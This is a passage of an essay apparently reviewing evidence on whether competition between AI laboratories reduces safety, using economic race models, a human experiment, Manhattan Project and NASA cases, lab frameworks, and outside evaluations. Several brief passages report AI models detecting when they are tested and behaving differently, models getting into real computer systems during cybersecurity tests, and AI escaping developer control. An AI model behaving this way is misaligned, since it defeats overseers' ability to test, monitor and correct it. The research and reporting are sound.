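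Now suppose all the laboratories are level and one considers arriving slightly earlier. The condition for slowing down follows in four steps, all expressed per month of time saved:

1. *The added danger.* If every laboratory arrived earlier, hazard would rise by V. Each laboratory contributes one Nth of the industry's hazard, so when only one speeds up, hazard rises by V/N.
2. *The gain from not waiting.* The laboratory gets its money sooner, which is worth r.
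3. *The gain in the contest.* Its chance of the prize starts at 1/N and rises by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N), or κ(N−1)/N². Multiplying by Π gives the gain in money. Dividing that by what the laboratory expects to receive, Π/N + B, gives a proportional gain of κ(N−1)Π / [N(Π+NB)].
4. *The balance.* The laboratory has no reason to change its speed when V/N equals the sum of the two gains. Multiplying both sides by N gives

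V = Nr + κ(N−1)Π/(Π+NB).

The right-hand side is the hurdle for slowing down. A laboratory delays another month only if doing so removes at least that much hazard. Under a common rule, all the laboratories arrive together, so delay doesn't change anyone's chance of the prize, and the rule accounts for the whole hazard. The hurdle is then only r, or 0.25% a month.

For three laboratories, Nr is 0.75% and the contest adds 7.5% × 2 × 3/6, or 7.5%, which makes 8.3% after rounding. The same calculation for two and four laboratories gives:

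| Laboratories | Nr | Added by the contest | Hurdle, per month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

If N is 1, there is no contest and the hurdle falls to r. A single programme with no outside rival would therefore choose the same pace as a common rule would set. Merging three laboratories into two would have a smaller effect, but would still lower the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points.

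These figures assume that an extra laboratory adds no danger by itself, since each one's share of the hazard shrinks as N grows. Gan also models the case where each laboratory carries a fixed amount of hazard. The contest's part of the hurdle then peaks at three laboratories, so each one may slow down as more join. The total danger still rises with each laboratory added, from one to five.

### A race, a pledge and a common rule

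The baseline inputs come mostly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed the takeoff period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Every laboratory spends 5% of its compute on safety. Gan then compares several ways of organising three laboratories:

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
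| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One laboratory holds back alone | 0.06% for that laboratory, 35% for the others | Differs between laboratories | 57% |
| Common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Laboratories could finish with only 0.06% of their compute because, in the model, compute doubles every six months and is nearly 3,000 times as plentiful after 69 months. The rule would be hard to keep, because a laboratory that secretly went back to 50% would have about 800 times as much compute for research as its rivals. Research speed in the model grows with the square root of compute, so that laboratory would progress nearly 30 times as fast at the same level of capability.

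One company's restraint achieves only 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three. The other two slow down somewhat, but only because the restraint is so extreme. In the baseline, a small cut in one company's speed leaves its rivals' speed unchanged. The rivals would slow down if the prize were larger relative to B, and speed up if the prize were smaller. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, and expect a credible promise of caution to make rivals more cautious too.

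The White House Accord, which provides for safety audits but no limit on speed, leaves the hurdle at 8.3%. Its audits might persuade laboratories to do more safety work. If they all raised their safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. They would also race harder, putting all their remaining compute into capability research, which would cancel part of the benefit. With a 25% safety share and a common rule, the chance would be 4%. Gan doesn't model how well auditors catch mistakes, so these numbers may understate the accord's benefits, but it's hard to see how it would slow any laboratory down.

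The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which cause is removed first. If speed stopped affecting who wins, the chance of catastrophe would fall by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the difference between the race and the common rule. But if each laboratory first took full account of the danger its own research creates, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then account for only 39% of the difference. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger it causes will take three times as much risk for the same prize.

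The results are less dramatic when Gan refits the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The hurdle for three racing laboratories falls to 1.7% a month, and a common rule would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. The contest explains 69% of that difference by the first way of counting and 20% by the second. The model no longer fits if the chance at full speed is below about 12%, because a month of delay then removes so little hazard that laboratories would spend more than half their compute on research even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5–10%, but these aren't directly comparable because they don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

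The value of delay is also an assumption. Gan takes from the same scenario the judgement that strict safety rules would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause. A pause would reduce the risk this much only if safety research progressed quickly. If researchers learned nothing during the pause, it would only prolong the time that people live with dangerous systems, so a racing laboratory would not choose it and a common rule would not require it. These percentages are therefore much better for comparing arrangements than for predicting what will happen.

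### Why complete openness would slow the race

Openness slows development in this model. If every laboratory immediately published each discovery about capability, all of them would always work from the same frontier. No laboratory could get ahead, so none would gain a competitive advantage by hurrying. Each laboratory's research would also advance everybody's systems and increase the danger to everybody. With three equal laboratories, one laboratory's extra research would have a third of the effect on both the arrival date and the hazard. Those fractions cancel, so each laboratory would choose the same pace as under a common rule, 69 months.

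Real releases are far from this. A company that publishes late keeps its head start until it publishes. Open-weight models lagged behind closed ones by about four months in early 2026, and at the baseline κ a four-month lead multiplies a laboratory's odds by about 1.35. Companies also keep part of their research private, which can put them ahead again. A foreign laboratory can read what the domestic ones publish without sharing its own work in return, an effect that Gan leaves out.

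The model also omits two things that matter for distributed research. The first is that laboratories that share their work can avoid repeating each other's failures, which would speed them up in practice. In the model, the pace of the shared frontier depends on the laboratories' average effort, so three that share everything progress no faster than one. The second is the misuse of downloaded models, the main objection to open weights, because the model's hazard covers only AI that escapes its developers' control. The result is a good argument that sharing removes one motive for haste, but it gives only weak support for publishing everything.

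### Rivals that can watch each other

The laboratories in these models choose once and can't react to one another. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change their speed at any moment, within a range from 0 (a complete pause) to 1. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

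Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, the danger is the same at any distance above the threshold. What the firms do then depends on how large the danger is:

| Danger per unit of time | Example with α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1−g)(α−β) | Below 0.5 | The firms race, and no equilibrium keeps both at the threshold for good |
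| Between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α | 0.5 to 1 | The firms may race or may stay at the threshold, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1−g)α | Above 1 | The firms can stay at the threshold, and racing at every opportunity is no longer an equilibrium |

The lower limit is the point at which racing for ever and staying at the threshold for ever are worth the same to both firms. Above the upper limit, even a leader whose rival always races would gain by waiting at the threshold for a while. Between the two limits, both firms would be better off staying at the threshold, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. One strategy that works is for each firm to stay at the threshold as long as the other does, and to race for ever if the other breaks away. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both make restraint easier.

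So selfish firms can sometimes restrain themselves without a government, but only because each can see what the other is doing. If a firm's newest models stay hidden for a while, it can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, restraint may survive a short delay but not a longer one. Knowledge of a close rival therefore makes restraint possible when firms can respond to each other, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* warns that it is dangerous when they choose only once.

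The result depends mainly on the assumption that both firms can see the same safety threshold. Nobody can say today exactly how capable an AI model may become before it is too dangerous. If one company thought the threshold was higher than the other did, its ordinary progress would look like cheating to its rival, and the rival's threat to race for ever would turn an honest disagreement into a permanent race.

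### Competition that rewards safety

Rivalry can also make companies more careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the damage to its reputation. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies then decide how much extra training to do, and finally compete for customers.

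The agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its competitors, but this doesn't help the industry as a whole. The provider may spend too little, because its work makes every agency's chatbot safer but it has to bargain for its fees and receives only part of the benefit. More competition doesn't always help, because it also reduces the agencies' profits and so the reward for improving the chatbot.

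In both this model and Gan's, a company gains by taking customers from its rivals. That incentive raises safety among travel agencies, because accidents quickly cost an agency money, but lowers it among frontier laboratories, because the reward depends on being early and everyone bears the danger. Tsoy covers everyday errors, explicitly excludes catastrophes and has only one provider, so it can't show whether competition between Anthropic and OpenAI makes them safer.

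*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for frontier AI, makes a similar distinction. It predicts that fierce competition will lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, partly because safer products are often better products. But it argues that companies neglect research into rare catastrophes, and cites reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Distinguishing between these two kinds of risk seems the most sensible way to reconcile the models.

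### An experiment with 338 people

Models assume that people work out their best strategy, which real people may not do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online and paired them. Each person played a company developing a technology, and in every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time.

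A Safe choice moved a player one step forward and an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 rather than 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average game lasted nine rounds. At the end, the player who was further ahead won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players could see each other's last choice, position, points and accumulated risk.

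Before the experiment, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate task, to predict their choices. But the two groups didn't differ significantly, and willingness to take risks didn't predict choices. The researchers added the 10% group later.

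The rules may explain part of this. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and gets 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins 110.4 points but has a 10% chance of losing them, so the average score is about 99. Even in the most dangerous group, then, one Unsafe choice against a safe rival raised the average score by about 40 points. The game is closer to the 2013 model, in which the smallest lead decides the race, than to a market where customers can switch to a later product.

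Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices from the second round onwards. The rival's previous move was the strongest predictor of a player's choice. When the two were level and a player had just chosen Safe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

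Falling behind mattered too, but the evidence is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of a lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left the player's first choice out of the analysis. The relationship also depended on the player's own last move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest a bigger lead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely.

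The experiment is decent evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking, but it doesn't show that rivalry causes unsafe choices, because every player had a rival and there was no group without rivals for comparison. The researchers found the main patterns only after their predictions had failed. They also warn that earlier rounds influence both players' later moves, so the association between the players' choices may not be causal. Setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the race models are mostly about harm to everyone. Company executives might well behave like people recruited online, but they have boards, lawyers and much more time to think.

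### Revenue, foreign rivals and better evidence

The models support only the conclusion that rivalry reduces safety when arriving first is very valuable, precautions take time, and most of the harm from a failure falls on other people. All three conditions are plausible for frontier AI, but nobody has measured them.

Unlike real companies, Gan's laboratories also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period. Serving paying users leaves a company less compute for research, but needing a better model to keep those users gives it another reason to hurry. This affects the main result, because Gan sets κ at whatever value makes racing laboratories spend half their compute on research. OpenAI did spend about half its compute on research in 2025, but it may have done so partly because better models bring in new customers even without a rival. If so, the model attributes the effect of that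 motive to the contest and exaggerates what a common rule could change.

Most of the models also leave out foreign competitors that the rule wouldn't bind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, finds that a country that is behind and only moderately hostile won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If China were in that position, an American slowdown could let it catch up and give it a reason to take the risk. A common rule for three American companies might then reduce the danger at home but increase it abroad. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may apply to the United States and China as well as to firms, but the two governments would have to be able to observe each other's progress.

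Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model could help test these ideas. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed how they divided their compute before and after the announcement, researchers could see whether rivals slow down in response, as Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect, or carry on as before, as Gan's baseline predicts for a small restraint. Other events in the same weeks might also have influenced the rivals, so convincing evidence would require a number of such cases.

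Economists could estimate κ from sales records. Whenever one company releases a clearly better model, they could count the customers it wins and how many stay after a rival catches up. If most leave, a head start is worth little and the race should be weaker than Gan assumes. To estimate the value of a month, evaluators could compare equally capable models trained at different times and check whether the later ones misbehave less often on tests their developers hadn't seen.

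A better experiment would randomly assign some people to play alone and others to play against one, two or four rivals. The rewards for speed would be the same for everyone, and every player would lose their points in a disaster. The most direct evidence would come from the laboratories' release records. For each release, an evaluator could record how many days the company spent on safety tests, how many planned tests it shortened or skipped, and whether a competitor had just released something better. If companies cut their testing soon after a rival's release but not at other times, that would be much stronger evidence that rivalry reduces safety than any of the theoretical models can provide.

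## What programmes, laboratories and open developers have done about safety

Nobody has yet collected release records of that kind, so a comparison of actual conduct has to rely on accident inquiries, company policies, press reports and a few outside reviews. This evidence is uneven, because investigators study disasters more closely than near misses and companies choose most of what outsiders see. It is still enough to test one argument for a single programme, that a developer without rivals would have less reason to hurry.

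### The Manhattan Project and the missing rival

The Manhattan Project took at least one extreme risk seriously. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the fire could spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon judged this extremely unlikely, and Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later worked out the details by comparing the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation. The losses were larger at every temperature, so the reaction would die out. In their report, dated August 1946, a year after the bombs fell on Japan, they still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and rested on few experiments.

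So a government programme did check, in the middle of a war, whether its weapon might end the world. But only its own members could review the answer, and confident experts make mistakes. In 1954 Los Alamos expected about 6 megatons from its Castle Bravo test and got 15, because the designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The United States had a second weapons laboratory by then, at Livermore, but that didn't prevent the mistake.

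Secrecy inside the project created its own dangers. Richard Feynman later recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant didn't know how much uranium they could safely store in one place, because the Army hadn't told them what it was for. Los Alamos discovered this when it sent a physicist to inspect the plant. Oppenheimer then had Feynman tell the plant's managers that Los Alamos couldn't take responsibility for the plant's safety unless their staff learned the facts, and the Army agreed to tell them. People in the same organisation don't automatically share what they know, but a central programme can correct such a problem quickly once somebody senior knows about it.

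The two best-known accidents at Los Alamos happened after the war. On 21 August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night when he dropped a metal brick onto a plutonium core and set off a burst of radiation. He died within a month. The following May, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a shell around the same core when the screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Los Alamos then switched from doing such experiments by hand to doing them by remote control. Slotin may have felt rushed, because tests in the Pacific were due that summer, but habit and overconfidence explain the accidents better than fear of a rival does.

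The programme also kept up its pace after its original rival had gone. Germany had decided against a full bomb programme in 1942, mainly because it would take too long and use scarce labour and materials. By late 1944 an American intelligence mission had found papers showing how little the Germans had done. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos that December, apparently the only scientist to resign for reasons of conscience. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to save time than after Germany's surrender. The war with Japan was one reason, and President Truman also wanted a result in time for his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, which opened the day after the first test. Wartime is an unusual setting, but the case shows that people in a large programme can keep hurrying for new reasons after the first one disappears.

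### Three inquiries at NASA

NASA offers a better comparison, because it ran American human spaceflight for decades with a strong foreign rival at first and later almost none.

The Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad in January 1967. NASA's review board found a sealed cabin full of pressurised oxygen, a lot of flammable material, vulnerable wiring and a hatch that the crew couldn't open quickly. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket had no fuel in it. The agency was trying to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon and meet President Kennedy's deadline. Three months later the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in a spacecraft with known faults, so haste probably hurt both sides. But after the fire NASA grounded its crews for more than 20 months and redesigned the capsule while the race was still on, so a long pause was possible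 despite the rivalry, at least after a public disaster.

In January 1986, long after the race to the Moon had ended, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol advised against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* below 12°C, the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. They were concerned that rubber seals in the boosters might stiffen. NASA managers challenged the advice and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The shuttle took off the next day at about 2°C, a seal failed and seven people died.

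The presidential commission that investigated the accident blamed it partly on the launch schedule. The government had planned to send nearly all its satellites up on the shuttle, and the commission wrote that relying on one vehicle had created "relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate". NASA had flown nine missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year. Feynman, a member of the commission, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights over the life of the programme.

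The second was *Columbia*, in 2003. A piece of foam hit its wing during launch, engineers asked for pictures of the damage, and managers didn't pursue the request. Although Russia was by then a partner in the International Space Station, the investigators found that NASA was pushing to finish the station's core by 19 February 2004. Managers had promised that date to sceptical politicians, and headquarters had given out a screen saver that counted down to it. The investigators recommended a technical authority with its own budget, so that the people who judged safety wouldn't depend on the managers who had to meet the deadline.

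In these cases, removing rivals did not remove schedule pressure, which came from budgets, promises and customers who had no other supplier. A second supplier can even make it easier to stop. When Boeing's Starliner capsule developed thruster faults in 2024, NASA sent it home empty and brought its two astronauts back on a SpaceX capsule. The managers would have had a much harder choice if Starliner had been the only American vehicle.

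NASA's accidents don't show that a single AI programme would be as hurried as competing companies, because they are a few famous cases and nobody knows which launches a NASA with competitors would have attempted. They do show one advantage of a single programme: a president or Congress can order a public inquiry and force witnesses to answer. An inquiry is less useful after an accident that nobody can recover from.

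### What laboratories promise if a rival goes first

AI companies set out most of their safety rules in documents called frontier safety frameworks. A framework names dangerous capabilities, such as serious help with biological weapons, and describes how the company will test for them and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

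Several frameworks include provisions for when a rival is less careful. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Those conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

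Anthropic's change was bigger. Its original policy committed it to pause training if it couldn't make a more dangerous model safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped that unilateral commitment. *TIME* reported that Anthropic would now consider a delay if it both led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also promised to publish regular reports on risk, with outside review of some of them.

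The race models predict reasoning like Kaplan's. The Future of Life Institute finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause. One of its reviewers thinks Anthropic's retreat undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stop together on terms that everyone can verify.

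This is the clearest direct evidence that rivalry affects safety rules, because the companies cite rivalry as their reason, but it is weaker evidence about what they do. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks without any rival agreeing to do the same. A company can break a strict promise or do more than a loose one requires, so changes in wording may overstate or understate the change in safety.

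### Tests in a hurry

The best-documented case of hurried testing is OpenAI's GPT-4o. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that leaders had set a May launch date and that the safety team had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. Staff said the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. The model came out the day before Google's annual developer conference, which is consistent with the claim that OpenAI chose the date because of competition, but doesn't prove it.

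In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some people testing OpenAI's newest models had been given only days, whereas a GPT-4 tester had been given six months. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. That could well be true, and the number of days spent testing isn't by itself a good measure of quality. But one GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

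Both stories rely largely on anonymous staff and concern only OpenAI, which may simply have more employees who talk to reporters. Longer tests are also becoming less informative because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently.

### Letting outsiders in

Anthropic has given METR several kinds of access within a few months, which makes it possible to compare the terms.

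| Assessment in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 tests, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Could edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| Misalignment risk, October | The internal version of Anthropic's risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
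| Automated research, November | The internal risk report and extensive private data | Could redact private information, but METR could say that it had |
| Embedded team, from October | Access similar to an employee's | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |

The September test was unpaid, and METR (2026) called it preliminary. METR relied mainly on material Anthropic supplied and ran a few tests of its own. That is enough to catch an implausible claim, but a company could do a lot to mislead an evaluator by choosing which material to supply.

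The October review covered the danger of misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that their known faults should do little harm. It also argues that severe unknown misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably catch much of what remained. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February.

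In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that this rating was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that weren't public also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

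If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, that protection weakens with each new model, and the models are quickly becoming more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight. They saw only the report, so they couldn't check its claims against Anthropic's own records.

METR's reviews of the danger from automated research became somewhat more favourable. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had changed its threshold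 for automated research since February. Such a change can make a rule clearer as well as weaker, but Anthropic both sets its thresholds and decides whether its models have reached them.

Anthropic heavily redacted the parallel study of its research speed, leaving readers little to check. METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what was redacted. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's. This is still an improvement, because METR's reputation doesn't depend on sales of Anthropic's models.

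The embedded team began in October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that it has six members. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because bank examiners have legal authority and METR can only publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't release everything itself, because some facts would help criminals and others are commercially sensitive. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but its evaluators other than METR get less access and narrower rights to publish.

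OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter more than a redaction, because a warning about a model is most useful before its release.

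There is some evidence that outsiders make a difference. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had got into real computer systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that staff collecting material for METR then discovered a batch of records the search had missed. That batch contained a fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. METR's involvement therefore helped to expose a gap before METR had read the records. However, this is only one case, and it depended on Anthropic being willing to admit the mistake.

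### Who can stop a release?

OpenAI and Anthropic both have unusual legal structures meant to let certain people put the public's interest ahead of the shareholders'. Those people have considerable formal powers.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, although it held only about a quarter of the shares at the restructuring. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or stop its release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in 2025 that its proceedings were confidential and declined to say whether it had ever done either.

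In November 2023 OpenAI's earlier board used its greatest power and dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. The episode shows that a board's legal power can have little effect when staff could take their knowledge to a competitor. A single programme with no rival to hire its staff would be in a stronger position, though it would lose that advantage if they resigned anyway. The dispute wasn't about a particular safety test, so it doesn't show what would happen if the committee blocked a dangerous model.

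Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. It set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and were to gain, over time, the right to elect a majority of its board. The trust has chosen directors, including Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. It can't veto a release directly, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. No public record shows the trust removing a director or forcing the company to hold back a model. That might mean the trustees are timid, or that managers avoid decisions the trustees would oppose.

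Elsewhere the lines of authority are less clear. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's executives can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, a staff body separate from the foundation's committee. The institute couldn't establish who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes. Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases, and xAI's framework names nobody with the authority to decide. NASA's managers also had committees and safety offices when the agency lost space shuttles in 1986 and 2003, so a formal right to object is valuable only if somebody senior has to act on the objection.

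### What open developers test and publish

On the public record, open developers mostly test less before release than closed ones, even though they can't take back a model's weights once they have released them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have no published safety framework, and it gave all four an F for assessing risks.

The Chinese companies differ from one another. Z.ai answered the institute's questions and described some procedures for handling incidents. Alibaba has published more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and both companies have safety teams. Chinese law also requires security reviews of public AI services, though these mostly cover illegal or politically sensitive content. The institute's reviewers criticised the Chinese companies for leaving extreme risks to government guidance.

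In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, similar to GPT-4o's, and as better when the company's separate filtering system was switched on. Anyone who downloads R1 can leave that filter out, so testing the complete service reveals little about the risks of the weights alone.

Before OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it did the most relevant kind of test. Its researchers did what an attacker might do and trained the larger model further to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. Even then, the model didn't reach the level that OpenAI classes as high risk under its framework, and in biology it was only slightly better than other open models. OpenAI published the method and asked outside experts to comment on it. This shows that a developer can examine an open release seriously, but OpenAI had more money than the Chinese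 developers and was releasing a model weaker than its best one.

Behaviour after release may differ too. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst on a new measure of how AI systems behave when acting autonomously.

However, outsiders can examine an open model at any time and publish what they find. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both reported breaking the safeguards of Chinese open models, and neither needed the developer's permission. A closed company can limit an evaluator to ten days and remove confidential findings. Part of the bad publicity about open models may therefore come from outsiders having better access to them. That access can't explain the missing frameworks, which take little effort to publish.

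### What a safety rating measures

The most thorough comparison of AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose latest edition came out in July 2026. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas and surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew. The institute converted the grades to a scale where 4.0 is an A, averaged them within each area, then averaged the six area scores.

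| Company | Weights of its best models | Published framework? | Risk assessment | Governance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private | Yes | C+ | B | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Private | Yes | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Private | Yes | C+ | C− | 2.01 |
| Meta | Private since April 2026 | Yes | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Public | No | F | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | Some public | No | F | D− | 0.87 |
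| xAI | Private | Yes | D− | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Public | No | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Mostly public | No | F | F | 0.33 |

None of the nine companies graded scored above a D+ for preparing for the extreme dangers of future AI. None had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people to do harm. Only OpenAI said how the timing of its outside tests compared with its own use of a model, and it said the tests finished after staff had been using the model widely for some time.

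The scores look more exact than they are. OpenAI gets a C in the index's table and a C+ in its text, because its score of 2.28 is just below the boundary of 2.3. Reviewers could weight the indicators within an area as they liked, so two reviewers might grade the same facts differently. The index also can't measure how well a company protects its model weights, one of the most important precautions, because companies rarely disclose this.

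It also gives heavy weight to disclosure. One of the six areas is information sharing, and its ten indicators include whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. None covers whether outsiders can download the model. This probably lowers the open developers' scores somewhat, but it doesn't explain their low ranking. Dropping that area and averaging the other five letter grades leaves the top four in the same order and swaps Z.ai and Alibaba.

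The grades also reflect the situation in early June, before Anthropic's embedded evaluators, the White House Accord and the autumn's delays. A safety rating is much more useful for finding out what a company has failed to do, such as publish a framework or name somebody who can stop a release, than for estimating how likely the company is to cause a disaster.

### Structure, money, leadership and law

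The five companies that keep their best models private average 1.78 on the index, and the other four average 0.64. But Anthropic and xAI are 2.01 points apart, which is more than the gap between those averages. Both are American companies that compete at the frontier, keep their weights private and can afford enormous data centres, so something else must explain most of the difference between their scores. Their leaders' priorities are the obvious candidate. Money doesn't guarantee a high score either, since xAI has far more of it than Z.ai and scored lower.

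Closed developers may publish more partly because they are large enough for the law to cover them. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework only if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that the open-weight Kimi K2.5 was trained with about a seventeenth as many operations. European law hasn't made Mistral a leader, although many of the law's duties were still new when the institute collected its evidence.

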